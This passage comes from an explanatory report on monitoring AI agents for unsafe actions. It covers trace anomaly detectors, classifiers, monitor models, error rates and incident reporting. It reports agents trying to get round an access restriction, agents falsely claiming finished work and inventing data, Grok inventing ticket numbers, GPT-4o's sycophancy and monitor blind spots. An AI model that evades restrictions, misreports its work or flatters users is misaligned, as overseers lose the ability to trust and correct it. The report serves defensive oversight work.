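| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |

TraceAegis found more anomalies in every comparison, but in three of the four it also flagged more normal traces. At a false-positive rate of 7%, a purchasing agent that handles 1,000 ordinary requests would cause 70 false alarms each day if it received those requests daily. Results also depend on the language model. With Gemma 3 27B, the smallest model tested, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the normal clinic traces.

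Splitting traces into units made the largest difference. When Liu and colleagues removed the splitting, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS. Without it, the language model mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology in a single rule and left out a step.

TraceAegis also found 132 of 140 planted anomalies (94%) in a trial on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one anomaly, the agent wrote its report before running the test it was supposed to describe. Checking each step separately could easily miss this, because both steps are part of the agent's normal job. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this trial, so it doesn't show how much extra work the detector would create for the company's staff.

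This method typically fails when an agent does something new for a good reason. In the sales-report session, it would probably flag the password search because the agent had never used that tool before, but it would also flag the first use of a new translation tool. As with a SIEM's baselines, unsafe behaviour that is already in the history counts as normal. In TraceAegis, it would keep counting as normal until someone rebuilt the profile, because new traces can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. The method suits agents with a fixed workflow better than a general coding agent, which may do each job differently.

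### Classifiers trained on labelled traces

A classifier learns which combinations of features separate normal traces from unsafe ones, using examples that people or a script have labelled. It then gives each new trace a label or a score. Classifiers typically fail when they learn a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in later use.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained classifiers on traces from two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a writing assistant. They labelled a trace anomalous if the agents left the expected path, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. The classifiers used 16 features, including the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text processed. The researchers compared several methods, including XGBoost, which combines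 many decision trees, and SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal traces and needs no examples of failures.

On the stock market assistant, XGBoost had an accuracy of 98% and found 425 of the 438 anomalies in the test set, while SVDD had an accuracy of 96% and found 422. On the writing assistant, accuracy was 95% for XGBoost and 90% for SVDD. These figures make both models look better than they are, because nearly two thirds of the traces were anomalous, leaving few normal ones to misjudge. The published precision and recall imply false-positive rates on the writing assistant of 12% for XGBoost (6 of 49 normal traces) and 24% for SVDD (12 of 49).

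The labels also made the task easier. Under this scheme, a trace counts as a failure if the agent looks up two share prices with the same tool. A classifier can recognise such a trace because the trace has more total steps than unique steps, and both counts were among the most influential features. XGBoost may therefore have partly learned the labelling rule, which a short script could apply without training.

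Some test questions may also have appeared in the training data. The stock market data consists of 525 questions, each run with three sets of instructions and three models. That makes 4,725 traces, which matches the published results, although Pathak and colleagues give the total as 4,275. They don't say whether they kept all nine runs of a question together when they split the data. If they assigned runs at random, with 70% for training, nearly every question in the test set was also in the training set.

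XGBoost's 13 misses on the stock market assistant are more informative than its accuracy. SVDD missed the same 13 anomalies, so adding it would have caught none of them. Some were short wrong paths with no repetition or errors. A security team most needs help with these cases, since it could find errors and loops with simple rules.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much information a classifier needs about each tool call. One version received only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a number derived from the arguments. Another received the content of the arguments and responses, converted into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In the sales-report session, the metadata would show three uploads with the same tool, but the public address would appear only in the content.

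The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, file management and web search. It includes 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. Zavrak measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

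| Input to the classifier | Random split: same tasks in training and test | Split by task: only new tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the classifier is tested on new sessions of tasks that were in its training data. If most training sessions for a calendar task were attacks, it can learn to flag that task's combination of tools without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut doesn't work on new tasks, and the metadata version loses most of its apparent ability. Companies keep giving their agents new tasks, so the right-hand column is a better guide to performance in use.

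The table shows results for one type of graph neural network, a model that represents tool calls as points and the links between them as lines. A simpler method, XGBoost with content, did better. On new tasks, it reached 0.975, found 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of normal sessions, while the best graph network found 77% of attacks and flagged 11% of normal sessions. On ATBench, a collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost found only 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of normal sessions.

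Even with content, small changes were hard to detect. In one test run, a graph network found 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs but only 37% of those that changed inputs alone. Replacing one file path or document number hardly alters the text's overall meaning. The shop's refund for order 5013 instead of 5012 would be hard to detect for the same reason, but a rule that compares the two numbers would catch it.

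Zavrak also notes that the normal sessions came from eight language models but all the attacked ones came from a single model, so the classifier might partly recognise that model's writing style instead of the attack. A check found that metadata didn't reveal the model, but the content still might. A test using only that model's sessions would separate the two explanations, but the data set has too few normal sessions from it.

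### Error rates quoted second-hand

Zavrak compares these results with earlier papers, but some of the figures don't match the originals. Zavrak gives TraceAegis an F1 score above 0.94. In the TraceAegis paper, three of the five language models score that high on the clinic agent, but none do on the purchasing agent, where scores range from 0.739 to 0.936. The two agents' best scores also seem to be swapped in that paper's introduction. The "98% detection" that Zavrak attributes to Pathak and colleagues is the classifier's accuracy, and its recall was 97%.

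A more serious discrepancy concerns a false-positive rate of 66.7%, which Zavrak links to classifiers such as XGBoost and a set of 35,000 synthetic traces. The figure originally comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025), which trained a language model for the task and tested it on only 30 traces labelled by hand. The model wrongly flagged 10 of 15 harmless traces.

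The detector was worse than its 66.7% false-positive rate suggests. It called 9 of the 15 attacks and 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious. It called the other 11 traces suspicious and none benign, so a company that investigated both labels would have had to check all 30. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, and the detector called this data theft.

The same model answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly, compared with 43% before training. Knowing the terms for attacks evidently didn't enable it to recognise ordinary work. Del Rosario blames the training data. An estimated 90% of the 80,851 examples were about attacks, so the model saw too few harmless workflows to learn that an agent can take several steps in a row for a good reason.

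### Monitor models that read the trace

A monitor model compares a trace with the user's request and a description of what the agent may do, then returns a verdict, often with a severity level and an explanation. It needs no training on labelled traces and can recognise a violation that nobody has described in advance. Long traces are a practical problem. Wang and colleagues describe monitors that read the whole trace at once, monitors that work through it in sections, and systems in which one step selects relevant passages for another to judge.

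Claude Code's automatic check reviews risky actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the verdict. It also leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. A fast model call first decides whether an action looks dangerous. A slower call examines the same evidence at length only if the first call flags the action.

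| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Unsafe real actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more unsafe actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In the sales-report session, a remark such as "make sure everyone gets it today" could lead a monitor to approve the public website. Anthropic also tried a monitor that read only the tool calls. It missed fewer unsafe actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

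A monitor with a 17% miss rate may still do better than people approving each command. In a later study, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

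Many detectors produce results too late to prevent harm. Of the nine anomaly-detection studies that Wang and colleagues compare, only four describe methods that can produce a result while the agent is still working. Zavrak's classifier also needs the complete session, so it could help investigators understand how the sales report became public, but it couldn't stop the upload.

### Why synthetic traces may overstate field performance

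Researchers use synthetic traces because real incidents are rare and companies seldom publish them. But attacks generated from templates share patterns that a classifier can learn, such as a typical order of steps or choice of words. If the test traces come from the same templates, the classifier will recognise the patterns there too.

Invented attacks can also be more obvious than real failures. An attack written for a test may read a password file and send it to a clearly hostile address. In a real session, the agent often takes the unsafe step to complete a user's request, in the middle of an hour of legitimate work. Synthetic normal traces tend to lack the interrupted jobs, outages and odd but permitted requests that cause false alarms in practice.

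Anthropic's figures fit this explanation, since its monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of unsafe real actions. The comparison isn't exact, because the real cases included other types of action, such as deletions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes unsafe actions that nobody noticed.

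Synthetic tests can be too hard as well. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted attacks designed to evade the monitor into real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. A more useful test would combine planted failures of varying difficulty with a large sample of a company's ordinary traces.

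### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 account covers far more real use than any of these experiments. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had monitored its internal coding agents for five months and analysed tens of millions of traces. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, assigns a category and severity, and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

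About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, and many came from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against its operators. Over five months, that is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a human team can investigate.

In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a method that complied with it. A check of the final result would have found nothing wrong. The log showed that the wording of the developer's instructions had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI changed the wording, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

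The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through internal channels, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This shows that the monitor is useful, but it is weak evidence of how many cases it missed. Employees report what they notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, and these cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Cases that both staff and the monitor overlooked don't appear in either count. IT Brief UK doesn't give the number of staff reports, and agreement on five cases would mean much less than agreement on 500.

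The deliberate tests could provide a better measure because the testers know what they planted, but OpenAI would have to publish how many tests it ran and how many the monitor flagged. OpenAI reports a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though it says this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

Similarly, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest level for real conversations, but it may have missed a serious case or rated one as moderate. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor also didn't cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. With tens of millions of traces, that could still be thousands of sessions, and unusual setups may be less safe.

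The monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, so it could find the public sales report half an hour after publication if the session ended there. If the agent continued with other work for six hours in the same session, the review might not happen until the afternoon. OpenAI says faster reviews would improve security and might eventually make it possible to check actions before the agent takes them.

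### Snowflake's two-stage detector

The cloud data company Snowflake has published results for its detector, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. Like Claude Code's check, it uses a cheap model to screen everything and pass suspicious traces to a more capable one. The second model also receives information about the user's role and authorised work.

In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions of staff who test the company's security by attacking it. The detector initially found risky activity for every tester, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. This suggests that including the authorised scope prevents many false alarms. But the trial doesn't show whether the detector would flag a tester's agent that went beyond that scope.

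In a second trial, the detector checked about 12,000 traces from engineers and flagged three people. One alert was correct, as an agent had gone out of control and ended a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by ordinary software development that resembled a search for machines on a network. Even with the false alarms, the detector created little work for a security team.

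Snowflake now analyses about 18,000 internal traces a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36. A detector that misses incidents can also have a low flag rate, and the company gives no miss rate. In an additional evaluation, Snowflake had three other models review every trace, including those the detector had judged harmless, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This could have revealed missed incidents, but Snowflake doesn't say how many it found. The method would also overlook any incident that all three models judged harmless.

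These results, like Anthropic's, come from a developer that plans to sell the product it tested. OpenAI compared its alerts with staff reports, while Snowflake checked whether the three people it flagged had done anything wrong. Neither comparison is enough to calculate recall, so the figures can't show which detector is better.

### Written reasoning as an additional signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the sales-report session, the agent might write "The drive is blocked, so I'll look for another account" just before it searches for passwords. This gives a monitor an earlier and clearer warning than the tool call does. The reasoning can also help distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate attempt to get around a limit.

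Anthropic regards checks of actions and checks of reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop a harmful command even if the reasoning sounds innocent, and checking reasoning can find a harmful plan while each action still looks harmless. OpenAI's monitor reads both, while the check in Claude Code excludes the reasoning by design.

However, written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its decision, and training can make it weaker. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable text without behaving any better. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough of this grading would make reasoning less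 informative, and it aims to avoid it.

A monitor could therefore become less effective after an update to the agent's model, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Companies can check for this by repeating the same planted failures after each update, once with the reasoning and once without. They should also avoid closing an alert just because the reasoning looks harmless. If the log shows that an agent searched for passwords during an upload, the search needs an explanation, whatever the agent wrote beforehand.

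## Reports from users, staff, reviewers and outsiders

A monitor can only use what is in a session's records, but people often have other information. A customer knows whether her kettle arrived broken, and staff know that the shop shortened its guarantee last spring. They can therefore notice failures even when every log entry looks normal. But people also miss many failures, and many who notice one never report it.

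### Failures that people notice

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that her new toaster has a three-year guarantee, although the shop now gives only two years. A program could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the current terms, but only if somebody had foreseen the question. An employee who knows the terms would spot the mistake at once, while the customer might not find out until the toaster breaks in its third year.

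Tone is harder to put into a rule. If a man cancels an order because his wife has died and the agent replies "Great news, your refund is on its way!", the refund is correct and no word in the reply is offensive. Almost any human reader would notice that the tone is wrong.

Unfair decisions are hard to see from a single case. The agent might ask only customers who write in broken English for a photo of the damage. The shop's policy allows such requests, so no single one breaks a rule, and a customer who is asked for a photo doesn't know that others weren't. An employee who handles many complaints is more likely to suspect a pattern, which the shop can then check by comparing similar claims.

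When an agent takes an action it has permission for but shouldn't take, the person affected often has the best chance of noticing. In the gym assistant case, that person was the customer who lost her place on the waiting list.

AI systems also make false claims about their own work. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects examples that users posted online. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and invented data to make the repair look successful, but the user could see that the dashboard still didn't work. Another agent said it had saved files to disk when it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked it to check. A program could have caught the second false claim by checking the tool-action log, which would contain no call that wrote the files.

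### The channels

The table lists the main ways in which such observations can reach a company. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Channel | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Answers that users dislike | Users may like a bad answer |
| Complaints and support tickets | Harm that a customer has felt | They come late and rarely identify the session |
| Refused approvals | Wrong actions that haven't yet taken effect | They cover only actions that someone reviews |
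| Corrections and rejected code | The exact error, next to a better version | Changes of taste look like errors |
| Expert testers | Odd behaviour for which no test exists | Their doubts can be hard to put into numbers |
| Staff reports | Failures of internal agents | Staff may fear blame |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet | They show what could happen, not how often it does |
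| Affected third parties | Harm to people who never used the system | They may not know that AI was involved |

Complaints often go to a company that can't fix the fault. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product. Of these, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. By analogy, Ms Hoffmann would complain to the shop about her refund, and the model's developer would hear of it only if the shop passed it on. Wei and Heim also found that some developers had no channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms didn't always include a question about what had happened.

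Several reports of the same event can be useful. In US aviation, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite, about 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in its database and add details to another 7% that someone else has filed. For an AI incident, a customer might describe the harm and an employee might know which version of the agent was running.

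Collecting complaints about a chatbot through the chatbot itself is risky. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a user who submitted edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok. For months, Grok invented ticket numbers, review queues and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, so the user thought that staff had received the edits. A company can prevent this by letting only the ticket system issue ticket numbers, and by giving users a way to report problems without going through the model.

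### How a refusal becomes data

When a reviewer refuses a proposed action, the company avoids one mistake. To prevent the next one, it needs to know what the agent proposed, why the reviewer refused and what the agent had read beforehand. Suppose the shop now requires a supervisor to approve every refund above €50. A useful record of a refusal might look like this:

```
proposed call:  issue_refund, order 6120, €75
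trace:          session 9102, step 5
decision:       refused
reason code:    OUTSIDE_REQUEST
comment:        customer asked only about order 6119
```

The reason code comes from a short list, so staff can count refusals without reading every comment. The list should separate the agent's errors from ordinary events. If a customer decides to keep the toaster, the supervisor will also refuse the refund, even though the agent made no error.

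The trace number lets staff look for a common cause. In this invented week, supervisors reviewed 400 proposed refunds and refused 30. In 20 of the 400 sessions, the agent had read the lost-parcels page that caused the earlier fault.

| Reason for refusal | Agent had read the page (20 proposals) | Agent had not (380 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Order outside the request | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong amount | 0 | 3 |
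| Evidence missing | 1 | 5 |
| Customer changed their mind | 1 | 8 |

The shop would learn very little from the total of 30 refusals alone. The codes show that 12 of them concerned an order the customer hadn't mentioned, and these 12 are near misses. The traces show that such refusals occurred in 55% of the sessions with the page and in about 0.3% of the others. After the shop moves the page to the right folder, staff can rerun the 12 requests to check that the agent no longer proposes the extra refunds.

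Corrections can work the same way. If an employee changes "three-year guarantee" to "two-year guarantee" in a draft reply, the two versions show both the error and the right answer. Rejected code is less clear evidence of an error unless a reason is given, because a project may turn down a good contribution that it doesn't need.

An approval is weaker evidence than a refusal, because the reviewer may not have read the proposal. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the literature and 14 expert interviews, concludes that people review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful, and gradually lose track of what it has done. It therefore recommends monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. The conclusion is expert judgement rather than a measured effect, but it fits the low refusal rate among Anthropic's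 paid testers.

Approval fatigue also makes refusal counts misleading. If supervisors refuse 15 faulty refunds a week in January and 9 in March, the agent may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped looking closely. The shop can find out by mixing in planted faulty proposals, which the software never carries out. The number of real faulty proposals is then roughly

faulty proposals = faulty proposals refused / share of planted ones refused

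If supervisors refused 18 of 20 planted proposals in January, dividing that week's 15 refusals of real proposals by 0.9 gives an estimate of about 17 bad proposals. If they refused only 9 of 20 planted proposals in March, and 9 real ones, the estimate is 9 / 0.45 = 20. The agent would have become slightly worse while refusals of real proposals fell by 40%. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and it is rough because there are only 20 of them. If the share of planted proposals refused has fallen this far, the shop should ask for fewer approvals and keep them for large or irreversible actions, since more requests would add to the supervisors' fatigue.

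### GPT-4o in April 2025

Even attentive reviewers can't help if their company overrules them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Only the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, mentions that testers had doubts before the launch. It also describes the training and the decision to release the update.

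OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further.

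Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, to compare it with the old version, and these users seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

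OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanks everyone who had "spoken up", but neither account quotes a complaint or says how many there were, so we can't tell how much users' reports contributed to the discovery.

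OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups as one measure of whether the update was good, so a high score partly showed that the training had worked. This may explain why the A/B test gave no warning.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group of conversations. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of the old version's answers. The new version gets 84% in the 98% of chats that are ordinary, but only 40% in the 2% that are sensitive, where users are angry, frightened or about to do something rash. The average is 0.98 × 84 + 0.02 × 40 = 83.1%, so the update appears to be an improvement. OpenAI could detect this problem by looking at the sensitive chats separately. Sycophancy is harder to detect, because an angry user may enjoy hearing that he is right. If 90% of the answers in sensitive chats get a thumbs-up, ratings rise in both groups, and separating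 them would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires someone who judges the answers by a different standard, as the expert testers did.

Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over its testers' doubts. This is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If at least one tester had doubts about each update, giving every tester a veto would have blocked every update.

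When a tester's objection conflicts with the average, a company can test the objection rather than choose between them. A tester who finds the model "slightly off" could save the conversations that gave that impression and describe what seems wrong, for example that the model praises a bad business plan. Staff could then give 200 bad plans to both versions of the model and count how often each one approves. This would take a day or two and would either confirm the doubt or give the company a reason to set it aside.

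OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if A/B results look good. This last commitment matters most for detection, because better tests will still miss failures that nobody has thought of.

### Public collections of incidents

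Many users describe AI failures on social media. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects such posts from X. The UK AI Security Institute funded its prototype. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the prototype to look for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of users or developers) and related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

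The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or shock, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The cutoff score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which a mundane error was a less plausible explanation, and 895 posts met it. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

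Most of the 698 incidents are borderline cases, with 516 scoring exactly 5. Only one scored 8, a case in which an agent publicly attacked a maintainer who had refused its code. To check the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model with two human experts on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the experts' joint scores slightly better than the two experts' scores matched each other. But the researchers had chosen these posts to include many real examples, which are very rare in the full collection. If the model wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the 183,420 posts, there would be about 183 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

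For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that someone only showed to be possible.

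| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure depends mainly on how many researchers publish their findings. The share is 24% for generative AI agents that took the action themselves. Leaving out a single security researcher's website raises that share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected, but they are open about these limits.

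The registry also shows that raw harm rates can exaggerate the risk of autonomy. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those about assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are reported weaknesses or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for these differences in record type, the shares were 45% and 42%.

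### Why counts are not rates

An incident reaches the observatory only if someone notices it, considers it important and posts it with evidence. Suppose users notice half of the cases in which an agent deletes the wrong files, and one in fifty of those who notice posts a screenshot. A thousand deletions then produce ten posts. If users notice only one in twenty false answers and are equally willing to post, a thousand false answers produce one post. The collection would then contain ten times as many deletions as false answers, even though both were equally common. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the observatory's cases in 2026. Hospital staff and bank employees may see just as many failures but have to keep them confidential. The registry excludes systems that only decide who is eligible for something, such as a loan, so it can't show how common unfair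 decisions are.

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Of the factors that determine the number of reports, only the rate of incidents per use measures how safe the systems are. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June count. If use of agents had grown by 40% and users had become 40% more likely to post about incidents, the count would have risen by 96% (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) with no change in the agents' reliability.

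Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in how much people posted about the subject. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of their study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. Growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But several new agent products came out in those months, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many sessions people ran. The researchers say their method can't provide this denominator.

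Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a rate of harm, since heavy coverage of product launches would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Reporting delay distorts the most recent figures. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that some events in the AI Incident Database came to light late or waited for processing after the first report. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and the database contains 40% of them after one month, 70% after two and all after three. The last three months would then show 100, 70 and 40 incidents, which looks like a rapid improvement. If the delays are stable, dividing each count by the share that has normally arrived by then corrects for them.

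Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat incidents as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. They divide the course of a type of incident into six phases and try to infer the current phase from the reports. They could check the result for self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions. The phases they inferred from the AI Incident Database hardly matched those from the official data. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the phases matched 40% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.062 would mean a match about 44% of the time.

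Experts who read the same data found boundaries between phases that the statistical method had missed. For deepfakes, where no official count exists, the method found one lasting increase, in March 2022. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such methods can help organise expert judgement but can't replace it. A company that follows public databases therefore learns more from a new kind of incident than from a rise in the total. For example, a single credible report that an agent has taken over another agent's account is a good reason for the company to check whether its own agents could do the same.

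### What makes people report near misses

People have less reason to report a near miss than an incident, since there is no harm to repair. The usual model for encouraging such reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. According to Wei and Heim, pilots and other staff trust it for several reasons. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes reporters' identities, and with certain exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The industry also helped design the system and regularly receives information about hazards from it.

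Copying these rules isn't enough. A similar system for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete closely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

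A company can still use the same principles internally. Suppose an engineer gives an agent more access than it needs and then stops it just before it deletes a database. She is the best person to report the event, but the report will reveal her own mistake. If the manager who decides her bonus will read it, she may well keep quiet. Reports should therefore go to a team that has no say in pay or discipline. The promise not to punish needs exceptions, such as for someone who deliberately switched off a safeguard, and staff should know these exceptions in advance.

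Anonymity is hard to offer for AI incidents because a report is most useful with a link to the trace, which usually shows whose session it was. A completely anonymous report also leaves nobody to answer questions. Aviation instead keeps the reporter's identity confidential. For AI incidents, a small team could know who sent the report, ask its questions, and then remove the name and session number before anyone else reads it. Some people will still stay silent, because people fear being identified even in anonymous systems.

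Making reporting easy also brings in poor reports. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. The observatory kept only about one in 3,800 of the posts it collected, and could do so only because software read nearly all of them. A company can get better reports by adding a report button to the session that automatically attaches the trace, the time and the model version. The user then only has to say what happened and what should have happened. A person should still read a sample of the reports that the software filters out, because a complaint that the assistant has become "weirdly nice" would be easy to dismiss as a matter of taste.

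## From alert to confirmed incident: error rates, triage and escalation

Someone has to find out if an alert is real, whether it comes from a DLP rule, a monitor model or a customer's complaint. Most will be false alarms, even with a good detector, because unsafe sessions are so rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a month and 100 of them are unsafe. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the unsafe sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, which is a precision of about 0.9%. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 840 hours to find 90 unsafe sessions.

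With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the share of sessions that are unsafe, the general formula is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table shows the precision for a recall of 90%.

| Unsafe sessions | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the monitor caught all 100 unsafe sessions, precision would rise to only 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise it to 8%.

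The formula also explains why precision looks so high on balanced test sets. On the purchasing agent, one version of TraceAegis had a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 7%. Half of the test traces were abnormal, so its precision was 93%. If one trace in 10,000 were abnormal, the same detector would have a precision of 0.13%.

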